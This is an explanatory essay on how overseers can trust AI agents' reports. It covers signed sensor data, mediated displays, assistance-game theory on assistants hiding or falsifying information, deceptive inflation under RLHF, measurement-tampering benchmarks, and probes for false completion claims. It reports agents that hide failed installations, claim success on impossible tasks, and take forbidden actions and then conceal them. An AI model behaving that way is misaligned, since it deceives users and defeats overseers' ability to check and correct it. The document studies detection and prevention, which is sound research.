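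A tamper-indicating seal is meant to show whether anyone has opened an enclosure. Kouzes and Fuller recommend pointing a video camera at the seal, so that a cheater would have to defeat both at once. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), by specialists who look for weaknesses in such devices, warns that measures that only look secure are common in nuclear safeguards. These measures can build goodwill, but a monitor who counts them as evidence will be overconfident.

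### How the test-ban network signs its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world. They detect the waves that explosions send through the ground, the sea and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Many are on the territory of states whose own violations they might detect. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a chapter about the organisation that runs the network, describes how it authenticates the stations' data.

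A station signs its data with a private key kept in a tamper-resistant device that reports any attempt to interfere with it. In the newer data format, the station signs the output of each sensor channel and then the whole frame, which packages several channels together. The data centre in Vienna checks the signatures with the station's public key. Commands to a station carry signatures too, so an outsider can't pose as the data centre and order a recalibration.

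The network also tracks missing data. Frames carry sequence numbers, which help the centre tell which have arrived. Stations that transmit continuously must deliver at least 98% of the expected data, and 97% must arrive within five minutes. A host can still cut the connection, but the centre will see the gap. Seismic stations also report whether the door or lid over their equipment is open. The authentication scheme is still in use. In April 2026, the CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught station staff to generate keys and install certificates, the signed files that link a public key to its owner.

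Running such a system takes a lot of work. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes introducing signatures at an international monitoring body whose member states did not trust one another. A team at each site watched the equipment generate its keys, and several people at the key centre then had to approve the public key. Even staff who understood the system and thought it worked disliked the burden. Some member states also preferred a signature standard that could not be used for encryption. That standard uses a random number in each signature, which makes possible the hidden messages that worried Desmedt.

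Crawford and Chadwick conclude that trust depended not only on the signatures but also on the number of sites, the different kinds of measurement and the many people involved, all of which the organisation had before it signed anything. An overseer with one machine and one camera could copy the cryptography but would have none of these other grounds for trust.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

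Camera makers have applied a similar idea to ordinary photography. Most follow a standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from and what was done to it. A C2PA camera signs each picture as it takes it, and compatible editing software can add later changes to the record. Anyone who receives the picture can check the signature against the camera's certificate.

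By late 2026, such cameras were no longer only for news agencies. Pageau (2026), in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*, reports that Sony has launched a service that lets individual photographers share verification results as web pages. The service covers still images but not video.

The best-documented failure involved the Nikon Z6 III, which gained C2PA image signing in August 2025. Within weeks, Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, used one of the camera's normal shooting modes to make it sign an image it had not taken. That image passed a public verification tool, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). Horshack then got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

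Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). The pause only stopped new users from getting certificates (PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025). Revocation works only if the verification software checks whether a certificate has been revoked, and heise online's *Photo news* found that some verification sites kept accepting the false images.

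Newer products have had trouble too. Buchanan (August 2026) showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that Google's Pixel Camera app could sign files that never came from the sensor, even though the app holds the highest security rating C2PA currently defines.

All of this exploited weaknesses in the equipment and did not require breaking the mathematics of digital signatures. Kouzes and Fuller also put most of their effort into the equipment. A consumer camera is harder to protect than a treaty sensor because the person who might want to cheat owns it and can experiment on it in private for months, with no inspector visiting to check the seals.

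Apple's Reference Image mode, announced in September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro, signs the raw pixel data at the sensor. Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign the result. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes this as moving trust away from C2PA, presumably to Apple. Gregory (2026), who has campaigned for such features for more than a decade, welcomes the mode in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* and quotes Apple's promise that people will be able to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". Critics cited by InfoQ object that the camera may have been photographing a screen.

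### A genuine picture of a staged scene

A treaty might require a host to keep twelve containers of plutonium on a shelf, watched by a camera that signs its pictures. If the host covers the lens one night and replaces the containers with twelve empty copies, the next morning's picture will still be authentic. Its signature will correctly show that the right camera took it at the stated time and that nobody has altered it since, but the monitor will wrongly conclude that the plutonium is still there.

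Stronger cryptography would not help. Simmons puts the chance of guessing a valid 64-bit authentication code at 1 in 2^64, or about 1 in 18 quintillion. But if the host has a 1 in 20 chance of getting away with the fake containers, its overall chance of deceiving the monitor is still about 1 in 20. Other instruments have the same weakness. Allan Krass's 1985 survey of verification methods for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, listed camouflage and decoupling alongside falsified records as ways to defeat them. Decoupling means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock, so a seismometer would sign an accurate record of a small tremor.

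Defenders of authenticated data reply that the monitor should secure the sensor's position and surroundings as well as its output. The borehole stations were designed this way. Anderson describes seismometers in a steel tube inside a drill hole filled with concrete. Trying to dig them out would shake the ground, which the seismometers would probably record. Random inspections provided a further check.

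Cameras can have similar protection. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) tests whether the subject was three-dimensional, which should catch a photograph of a screen but not a set of solid fake containers. To detect those, the monitor could add other sensors. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) outlines a family of treaty monitors that includes door switches and motion detectors as well as cameras. Each device signs and numbers its messages and destroys its key if someone opens its case. The host would then have to explain why the door had opened during the night, or why the camera went dark. If the host had an independent 1 in 20 chance of fooling each of two sensors, its chance of fooling both would be 1 in 400. The real figure is probably higher, because a team that controls the whole building can plan for both.

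This reply is convincing for a seismometer in concrete, since few hosts can change the surrounding geology, but it is weaker for a machine that moves its own sensors. A signature also would not have made the 14-second clip from Cruise's car complete, though numbered frames and a duty to deliver all of them would at least have shown that more footage existed. A signed log of an AI agent's actions can have gaps too.

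Staging is also harder when the host doesn't know where the monitor will look. The missile shuffle never went ahead, and according to Anderson, a later treaty on medium-range missiles relied on sampling. The Soviets could name twenty silos, and the Americans would open them for Soviet satellites to photograph. The Soviets still depended on the Americans to open the silos, but the Americans had no access to the cameras.

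## The case that a mediated picture can serve the overseer better than a direct one

Trusted paths and signed data both aim to get the original signal to the overseer intact. In some jobs, though, people do better with a signal that a machine has simplified, added to or partly invented, so an overseer who insists on raw access may get evidence they can't use.

### Forces from surfaces that do not exist

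The clearest examples come from remote handling. In the early 1990s, most engineers in the field wanted the link between operator and robot to be so transparent that the operator would feel present at the remote site. Rosenberg (1992), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, proposed deliberately "corrupting the transparency of the interface" with "virtual fixtures", which are forces, sounds or images that a computer adds to what the operator perceives of the site. He had in mind something like a ruler, which helps people draw a straight line faster and better. A surgeon working through a robot might feel a hard plane inside the patient that stops the scalpel at a chosen depth, although nothing solid is there.

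In *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, Abbott, Marayong and Okamura distinguish guidance fixtures, which help keep a robot on a desired path, from forbidden-region fixtures, which help keep it out of places it should not enter.

Rosenberg tested the idea on eight people, who used a robot arm across the laboratory to move pegs between holes. Each wore a frame that tracked their right hand, and the robot copied the hand's position. They watched the robot through a camera and felt no forces from it. The fixtures were acrylic sheets in front of the operator, out of sight. When the frame's hand grip hit the sheets, they felt to the operator like surfaces beside the distant pegboard.

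The average movement took 1.62 seconds without a fixture and 1.05 seconds with sheets that funnelled the hand towards the target hole. Rosenberg puts the time saved at 19% to 53%, depending on the fixture, but he divided each saving by the average of the aided and unaided times. As a share of the unaided time, the savings are about 15% to 41%. Practice probably explains some of the improvement, since six people in a later session averaged 1.27 seconds with no fixture.

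The simplest fixture was a flat horizontal sheet that stopped the hand from moving down past the level of the holes. Rosenberg had already programmed the robot to ignore vertical movement, so the sheet made no difference to what the robot could do, but people still finished about 17% sooner with it. He concludes that they had been putting effort into a direction of movement that didn't matter.

These people were steering a robot, however, and nobody asked them to notice if it misbehaved. The experiment is good evidence that an invented force can help someone act, but it didn't test whether such a force would help them catch a fault.

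### Displays that run ahead of the robot

Communication delays slow remote work. In Rosenberg (1993), *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance*, the best fixtures removed nearly all of that slowdown for delays of up to 450 milliseconds. A predictive display addresses the same problem by simulating the robot and its surroundings. The operator works with the simulation, which responds at once, and the real arm makes the same movements a moment later.

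Rosenberg points out that this works only if the computer's model of the site is accurate, which restricts it to simple tasks in places whose layout people know in advance. The simulation may also mislead an overseer. If a part has slipped out of the gripper, the simulation may still show it there until the delayed pictures arrive. The prediction helps the operator steer, but only the delayed pictures are evidence of what the arm did.

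### What people miss when they can see everything

The argument for selection also applies to overseers who only watch, because they can attend to only so much at once.

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994 is a standard example. Lightning had upset the plant, and for hours alarms arrived every two or three seconds. Several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Britain's workplace safety regulator now advises that every alarm should be useful, relevant and tied to a defined response (HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*), which means leaving a lot out.

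Four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, point the same way. In total, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them. Two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the calculation were worse at correcting these mistakes. In the last, the researchers added a note saying that the apartments were unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

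AI agents produce much more to read than a price calculation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps alongside screenshots. In the first study, 12 people used it to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it, and only three people noticed.

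The researchers then designed a better view, which listed the task's requirements, each marked with a tick, question mark or cross, and the assumptions the agent had made. Each entry linked to the relevant part of the full record, which remained on the screen. Another 12 people judged four answers with this view and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary view | Guided view |
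|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the guided view helped people catch errors sooner. The reported averages imply that they caught no more errors, and that the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. People also became more confident about the errors they missed. This may be partly because the ticks came from the agent's own record, so the view showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. With only 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

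*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar gain in speed. Eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about agents' runs with a better-organised display, compared with 145 seconds with an existing one. But these questions tested whether people could find and understand information, not whether they could spot something wrong.

The evidence against handing people a raw record is fairly strong, but the evidence that a selection improves their judgement is weak. A clear sign that something needs attention does seem to help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily identified faulty code when a test visibly failed, but when faulty code passed the tests, they often missed the defects and remained confident. A selection that reliably raised such signs would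 be valuable, though someone or something has to detect the fault first.

### A helpful assistant that hides things

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that an AI assistant with exactly the same goals as its user would sometimes keep information from her.

In their model, a human and an assistant act in the same world over a series of steps, and each sees only part of it. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows her preferences, so the assistant has to infer them from what she does. Together they try to maximise the expected value of

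R(s₀, h₀, a₀; θ) + γR(s₁, h₁, a₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, h₂, a₂; θ) + …

Here s is the state of the world at each step, h and a are the human's and the assistant's actions, θ represents the human's preferences, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A pair of strategies is optimal if no other pair does better on average.

The assistant "interferes" if it chooses an action that gives the human less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. Here, one signal gives less information than another if anyone with the fuller signal could produce the poorer one by dropping or scrambling parts of it.

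If the assistant knows nothing that the human can't observe, it never needs to interfere with her observations. In one example, its best move is to turn error logging back on before installing software, so that she will learn if the installation fails. Systems trained on human ratings can instead have an incentive to hide such failures. But an assistant may need to interfere when it knows something she doesn't.

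Suppose a user asks her computer which versions of CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips, she can install. The assistant knows which ones will work with her other software, but it can influence her only by removing items from the list. If six versions are available and two would work, a random pick from the full list succeeds one time in three. If the assistant hides the other four, any version she picks will work. In every optimal pair of strategies for the user and the assistant in this game, the assistant hides something.

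This seems to contradict a classic theorem that more information never hurts a decision-maker who uses it well. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole strategy. If she knows its rule for hiding versions, she can tell from the short list which versions work, but not from the full one. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids interference in this broader sense. The assistant also doesn't need to hide individual items if it can tell her which versions to choose, though they note that messages take time to read and that she may misunderstand them.

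The other two results concern humans who don't play optimally. Someone who considers only the immediate outcome of each choice may never reveal a preference that the assistant will need to know later. Emmons and colleagues imagine such a person choosing between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, watches which she picks, and uses what it learns when it later chooses for her. She therefore chooses on false information, which goes further than leaving something out. The incentive to deceive her disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers. Their theorem also assumes that the assistant can communicate with her, which removes the earlier reason for hiding things.

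The third incentive comes from human error. Emmons and colleagues assume a person who usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. If the better option is worth d more than the other, she picks it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where a higher β means a more reliable chooser. In their example, she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4, the average. For β = 1, the formula gives:

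| What she reads | Chance of choosing correctly | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual, better setting worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Full manual, better setting worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full manual overall | 87% | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary prevents many mistakes, but most of them are minor, so it raises the average reward by less than 2%. The advantage also reverses for a much more erratic reader: with β = 0.1, the manual does better, at 2.60 against the summary's 2.39. For a given reader, the formula depends only on the gap in value, not on length, so the example does not show that long manuals confuse people.

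Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human chooses one of five products and the assistant can hide some of them. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four, which amounts to choosing for her. This should make an overseer uncomfortable, because even a system acting in her interest might leave her no real decision if it rated her as unreliable enough.

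### When the assistant's goals are in doubt

All three results assume that the assistant wants what the human wants. They also describe what would be best for the pair to do, and nothing guarantees that a trained system will behave that way.

The assumption matters because a short list looks the same whatever the reason for shortening it. Suppose the assistant has other aims and hides the two versions of CUDA that work. The human then always fails, whereas the full list would have given her a one in three chance. If a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, the filtered list is better as long as she is more than one-third sure that the assistant shares her aims, which is an easy condition to meet. But if the harm from a hostile filter could be 99 times the benefit of a good choice, she would need to be more than 99.3% sure.

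Emmons and colleagues show that interference can make the overseer less certain without giving her false beliefs, provided she knows the assistant's strategy or has well-founded probabilities for what it might be. But that strategy is usually what overseers are trying to find out. Shared goals may not keep her in control, either. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an assistant with the right goals to resist being switched off.

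*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how a mediated picture can help an overseer and why it depends on trust. A warehouse robot proposes to lift an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but its supervisor can't interpret the sensor data, so access to it would not help her. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, values a safe lift at 430 and a dangerous one at −840, and so expects to gain 49 (0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840). She therefore lets the robot go ahead, and the stack will probably fall. A request for review from the robot would have helped her if she had good reason to believe that it makes one only when it has found a danger. In Tong's model the two share a goal, which gives the robot a reason to follow such a rule, but a robot with other goals could stay quiet.

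### Keeping the raw data within reach

Defenders of direct access can accept most of this and still ask for the original data to remain available. The assistant could show all six versions of CUDA and mark the four that won't work, so the human would benefit from its knowledge and could still check a marked version if she doubted it. Emmons and colleagues' theorem supports this design, since an assistant that can explain itself has no need to hide anything from a user who plays her part well. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise fixed the problem with the odd apartments by adding a note, without removing anything.

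This reply is persuasive up to a point, but it works only if people look at the data. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise interviews with 17 developers that describe oversight in practice as spot checks and rules of thumb. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study had the agent's full record on the screen and could search the web, yet they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either view. One participant expected to check only some of the requirements in everyday use but to be glad to have them all, which suggests that evidence can reassure people even when they don't check it.

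A sensible policy would therefore require some inspections of the original data at random, not only when an overseer becomes suspicious. The data also need to be stored where the mediator can't edit them. An operator steering a robot through a predictive display has no time to study the delayed pictures, but a second person could watch them, or review a recording afterwards.

### An experiment that could decide between them

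Existing studies mostly test whether people can catch honest mistakes. A better test would randomly assign overseers to see only the raw data, only a selection from it, or a selection with the raw data available on request. Some of the last group might also have to make spot checks. The researchers would plant faults and make the selection conceal a known share of them. They would count the faults caught and the false alarms, and record how long each overseer took and how confident they were.

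If people catch a share r of faults from raw data and a share s from an honest selection, and the selection conceals a share c of faults completely, then the selection alone is better when

(1 − c) × s > r

For example, if r is 50% and s is 65%, people catch more faults with the selection than with the raw data as long as the selection conceals less than about 23% of faults. Reliably detecting the difference between r and s would take roughly 170 faults per group, about seven times as many as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had for each view. If people with raw data on demand caught nearly as many concealed faults as people with raw data alone, and more of the rest, there would be little reason to withhold the data. If they hardly ever opened it, the choice would depend on c, which nobody can estimate from the selections alone for a system already in use.

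## The case for making the reporting system truthful

Overseers can't tell from a filtered report how much it conceals. They could check more of the underlying evidence, but AI agents already do more than people can follow, and sometimes, as with the warehouse robot and its failing bracket, only the system can interpret the evidence. Many alignment researchers therefore hope either to train the reporter to be truthful or to detect false reports from its internal activity, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text.

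### Training on what looks good

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, software learns to predict which they prefer, and training adjusts the model to produce outputs that the software predicts people will prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this method under partial observability, when the people see only part of what the model did.

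Let s be everything that happened and G(s) its true value to the person judging. She sees only some evidence o(s), such as a log. She gives each sequence of events s′ that might have produced this evidence a probability B(s′ | o(s)), and judges by the average:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

Training then favours the policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs, whatever its average G. Her error can go either way:

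overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the one that is actually best. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if its average overestimation and average G_obs are both higher, so it looks better partly because the judge is more mistaken. It shows "overjustification" if its average underestimation is lower but its average G is also lower, so it gives up real performance to impress the judge. Their example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

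They prove that if what happened fully determines the evidence, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof uses the identity G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. The policy that looks best has a higher G_obs and a lower G than the truly best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

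### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user, and may then try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r. If the log shows only the drivers, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure, and the user assigns probability p_H to the hidden failure.

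A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The ambiguous log looks to her like 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding failures therefore looks better than showing them when

1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, or p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, her suspicion would have to exceed 83% to remove the incentive. The table gives averages for two situations.

| Agent's choice | True value: success 50% likely | How it looks: p_H = 50% | True value: success 10% likely | How it looks: p_H = 90% |
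|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, training selects hidden errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, CUDA will probably fail and the agent should stop, but the user is so suspicious that stopping looks like a cover-up. Training therefore selects a visible attempt anyway, which is overjustification. More suspicion would fix the first situation, because once p_H passes 83%, training selects the visible attempt, which is the best choice there. In the second situation, more suspicion only replaces deceptive inflation with overjustification.

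Lang and colleagues got the same choices in simulations. They then gave the learning software an exact model of what the judge could see and believed. This corrected three of their four test cases, including the second situation above but not the first. In the first, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the judge's feedback can't show how she values each case. The second situation has the same ambiguity, and they attribute the correct result there to luck.

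A further difficulty is that an agent writing its own report can choose what the judge reads, whereas in their model the evidence depends only on the state of the world. One remedy they suggest is to let people question the AI about what it did, if someone can find a way to get truthful answers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. A system that can predict what a camera will show after someone tampers with it may well encode information about the tampering. The obvious way to extract it is to train the system on questions whose answers people know. But the system could learn to give either the true answer or the answer that a person looking at the same evidence would believe. These two rules agree on every training question that people answered correctly, and differ only where people would be wrong.

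Part of the problem can be tested by studying measurement tampering, which means making measurements look good without achieving the outcome they were meant to show, as when a coding agent forces its tests to pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which a detector must distinguish real successes from fake ones that pass every measurement. During training, the detector gets the true answer only for easy cases.

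The usual score for such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The last column below shows how well a language model could predict whether every measurement would pass, a separate task from detecting tampering.

| Question | Measurements | Easy cases | AUROC for predicting the measurements |
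|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault after this code runs? | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Code built from 29 simple templates | 0.93 |
| Will the AI in this story reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | Simply written stories | 0.91 |
| Does this text meet a certain condition? | Three properties of a rewritten version | A separate set of conditions | 0.75 |
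| Is this program correct? | Five to ten tests | Programs of four lines or fewer | 0.80 |

In one fake success, a "robber" removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code has changed the vault so that it reports a diamond's shine and name. The training data for this task had 5,000 easy cases and 20,000 hard ones, of which 10% were fake successes.

Most of the methods use a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a score. One method trains the probe on cases where the measurements disagree, since a clumsy attempt at tampering may affect only some of them. Another first removes the part of the internal activity that corresponds to "all measurements pass", in the hope that what remains will include information about the truth.

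Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond task, though the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. Looking for disagreement worked best on the stories but was far from perfect, and some probes trained only on easy stories did worse than guessing. No new method narrowed the gap much on program correctness, the most realistic task.

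Later methods are more capable but still uneven. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for unusual internal activity in models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Their detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how strongly a model's behaviour on a new case depends on trusted examples. It reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on planted behaviour. The method also worked against attacks designed to disguise the internal activity. However, it was tested mainly on backdoors, and a method that detects a planted trigger may not recognise a fake diamond.

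### Detecting false claims of completion

More recent experiments apply probes to agents' own reports. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to detect reports that claim success when the agent has not completed the task as required. They ran three small open models on four types of solvable task and five types of impossible task, where, for example, the file reader was broken or the required document didn't exist. Of the 3,210 usable runs, 940 ended in a false claim of completion.

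Their probe combines internal activity from three points in the run: the first step (h₁), a weighted average of the last two or three steps before the report (h_recent), and the report itself (h_final). It estimates the probability of a false claim as

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · [h₁, h_recent, h_final] + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. On tasks kept out of training, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93. The best AI judge, which could read what the agent had done, scored 0.83 to 0.84. Both judge models are old by now, so the probe's lead might shrink against a newer one.

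These scores need a more demanding baseline than 0.5. Every false claim came from an impossible task, but the truthful reports included 1,431 successes and only 839 honest admissions of failure. A detector that merely recognised impossible tasks would rank every false claim above every success and then guess between false claims and honest admissions. Its AUROC would be about

(1,431 × 1 + 839 × 0.5) / 2,270 ≈ 0.82

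The judges barely beat that. The probe did clearly better. If the test tasks had the same mix, its average score implies an AUROC of at least about 0.79 for telling false claims from honest admissions, which is useful but much less impressive than 0.92.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to correct agents. When the estimated risk passed 50%, the agent had to review its evidence and, if necessary, admit failure. On impossible tasks where Qwen3-8B was told not to give up, this cut its rate of false claims from 81% to 20%. Telling the model to be honest alone cut the rate to 33%, and combining that instruction with the probe cut it to 10%. The reported average reduction of 40.6% is in percentage points, from about 57% to 16%, which is a relative reduction of about 71%. Agents also used less compute because they gave up on impossible tasks sooner. The main comparisons don't include agents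 that reviewed their evidence on every run, so some of the benefit may come from the review itself rather than from using the probe to decide when to require it.

### Reminders, logs and internal signals

An agent might report falsely because it has lost track of what it did, in which case showing it the record should help. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested this with four open models on simulated office and computing tasks. Each task had two versions that differed in one fact, which determined whether a certain action was allowed. In one run, an agent had to cut a cloud-computing bill and learned that it must not stop one cluster of machines. It stopped the cluster anyway, then asked for permission as if it had not yet done so. The owner refused, and the agent said in its final report that permission had been denied, without mentioning that the cluster was already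 off.

The researchers went back to the moment before each report and added one message. A reminder to check the report against the actions taken increased the number of false reports. In runs where the agent had asked permission after acting, inserting the true activity log reduced the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%. The agents already had the relevant facts, so forgetting explains little of the problem.

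A third message asked for a report in four fields: status, evidence, limitations and next action. In the same kind of run, this form cut false reports by one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, from 76% to 30%. In a wider set of unauthorised runs, it raised false reports from 16% to 42% in gpt-oss-20b, which tended to fill in the form by asserting that it had complied. Fayyazi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the models' internal activity, from which a probe could recover the decisive fact in 94% of cases for Muse but only 3% for gpt-oss. Across the four models, the more often the probe succeeded, the more the form helped, but four models are too few for this to be more than suggestive.

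Internal activity also gave some warning of a false report before the agent wrote it. The main preregistered test gave an AUROC of 0.745, mostly because of agents that had asked permission after acting. For other false reports, the AUROC was 0.56, close to chance. A later combination of several probes reached 0.85, compared with 0.82 for a text classifier trained on the same cases and 0.68 for an AI monitor that read the agent's written reasoning. When agents were instructed to keep permissions out of that reasoning, the probes scored 0.88, the classifier 0.79 and the monitor 0.65. Internal signals may therefore be most useful when an agent has reason to hide something from readers of its text.

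Even so, acting on the probes' flags would be laborious. At a threshold that flags 10% of honest runs, the combined probes caught 60% of false reports. The test had 65 false reports in 959 runs, so the probes would have caught about 39 of them and raised about 89 false alarms.

Intervening before the forbidden action worked better than trying to correct the report. The researchers used another probe to check every proposed action. The first time it flagged one, they altered the agent's internal activity and had it choose again. After that, the software asked an approver before running any flagged action. Across three models, the share of runs with an unauthorised action and a false report about it fell from 9.6% to 1.1%, mostly because there were fewer unauthorised actions to conceal. The approver was a simulation that applied the task's rules correctly, so a busy person might do worse. With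 the intervention, gpt-oss still broke the rules in 60% of runs, down from 78%.

### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI has tried to remove models' incentive to hide cheating. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated loses nothing in training by admitting it.

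Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it then fails to confess. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. The training made confessions only modestly more honest, because the model often confessed without it.

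The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the reward, which depends on the grader. If the grader sees only part of what happened, Lang and colleagues' argument applies to the confession too, and training will favour confessions that look candid, whether or not they are. The model also can't report mistakes it hasn't detected.

### Whether a check on easy cases carries over

All these experiments depended on another way to establish the truth. Roger and colleagues could inspect the code that moved the diamond, Xu and colleagues had made the tasks impossible, and Fayyazi and colleagues had complete activity logs. Someone has to compare a probe's output with such evidence to know what the output means.

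Checking a report against a complete log can still give the wrong answer. Fayyazi and colleagues used an AI judge to compare each report with the log, then had a different AI audit a sample without knowing which experiment each report came from. In three groups of reports written without any corrective measure, the auditor rejected 42% to 71% of those the judge had labelled candid. The groups were small, with 14 to 24 reports labelled candid in each.

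Defenders of these detectors can argue that the detectors need outside evidence only for calibration. If false reports have the same internal signs in easy and hard cases, an overseer could calibrate a detector on the easy cases and then use it where nobody can check the reports.

Some results support this. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on limited data generalised reasonably well to logically altered statements and to question answering. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a probe trained on simple factual statements detected deception in role-playing. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 87% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Censored Chinese models, the paper's main subject, are a good further test because outsiders can look up the facts the models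 withhold.

Other detectors did much worse on unfamiliar cases:

| Detector | New cases | AUROC on familiar cases | AUROC on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-8B | Web research tasks | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Fayyazi and colleagues' probe for unauthorised actions | A type of rule left out of training, on average | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The same probe | Budget and service limits | 0.97 | 0.64 |
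| Probe for true statements, early layers | Negated versions of the statements | Nearly 1 | About 0 |

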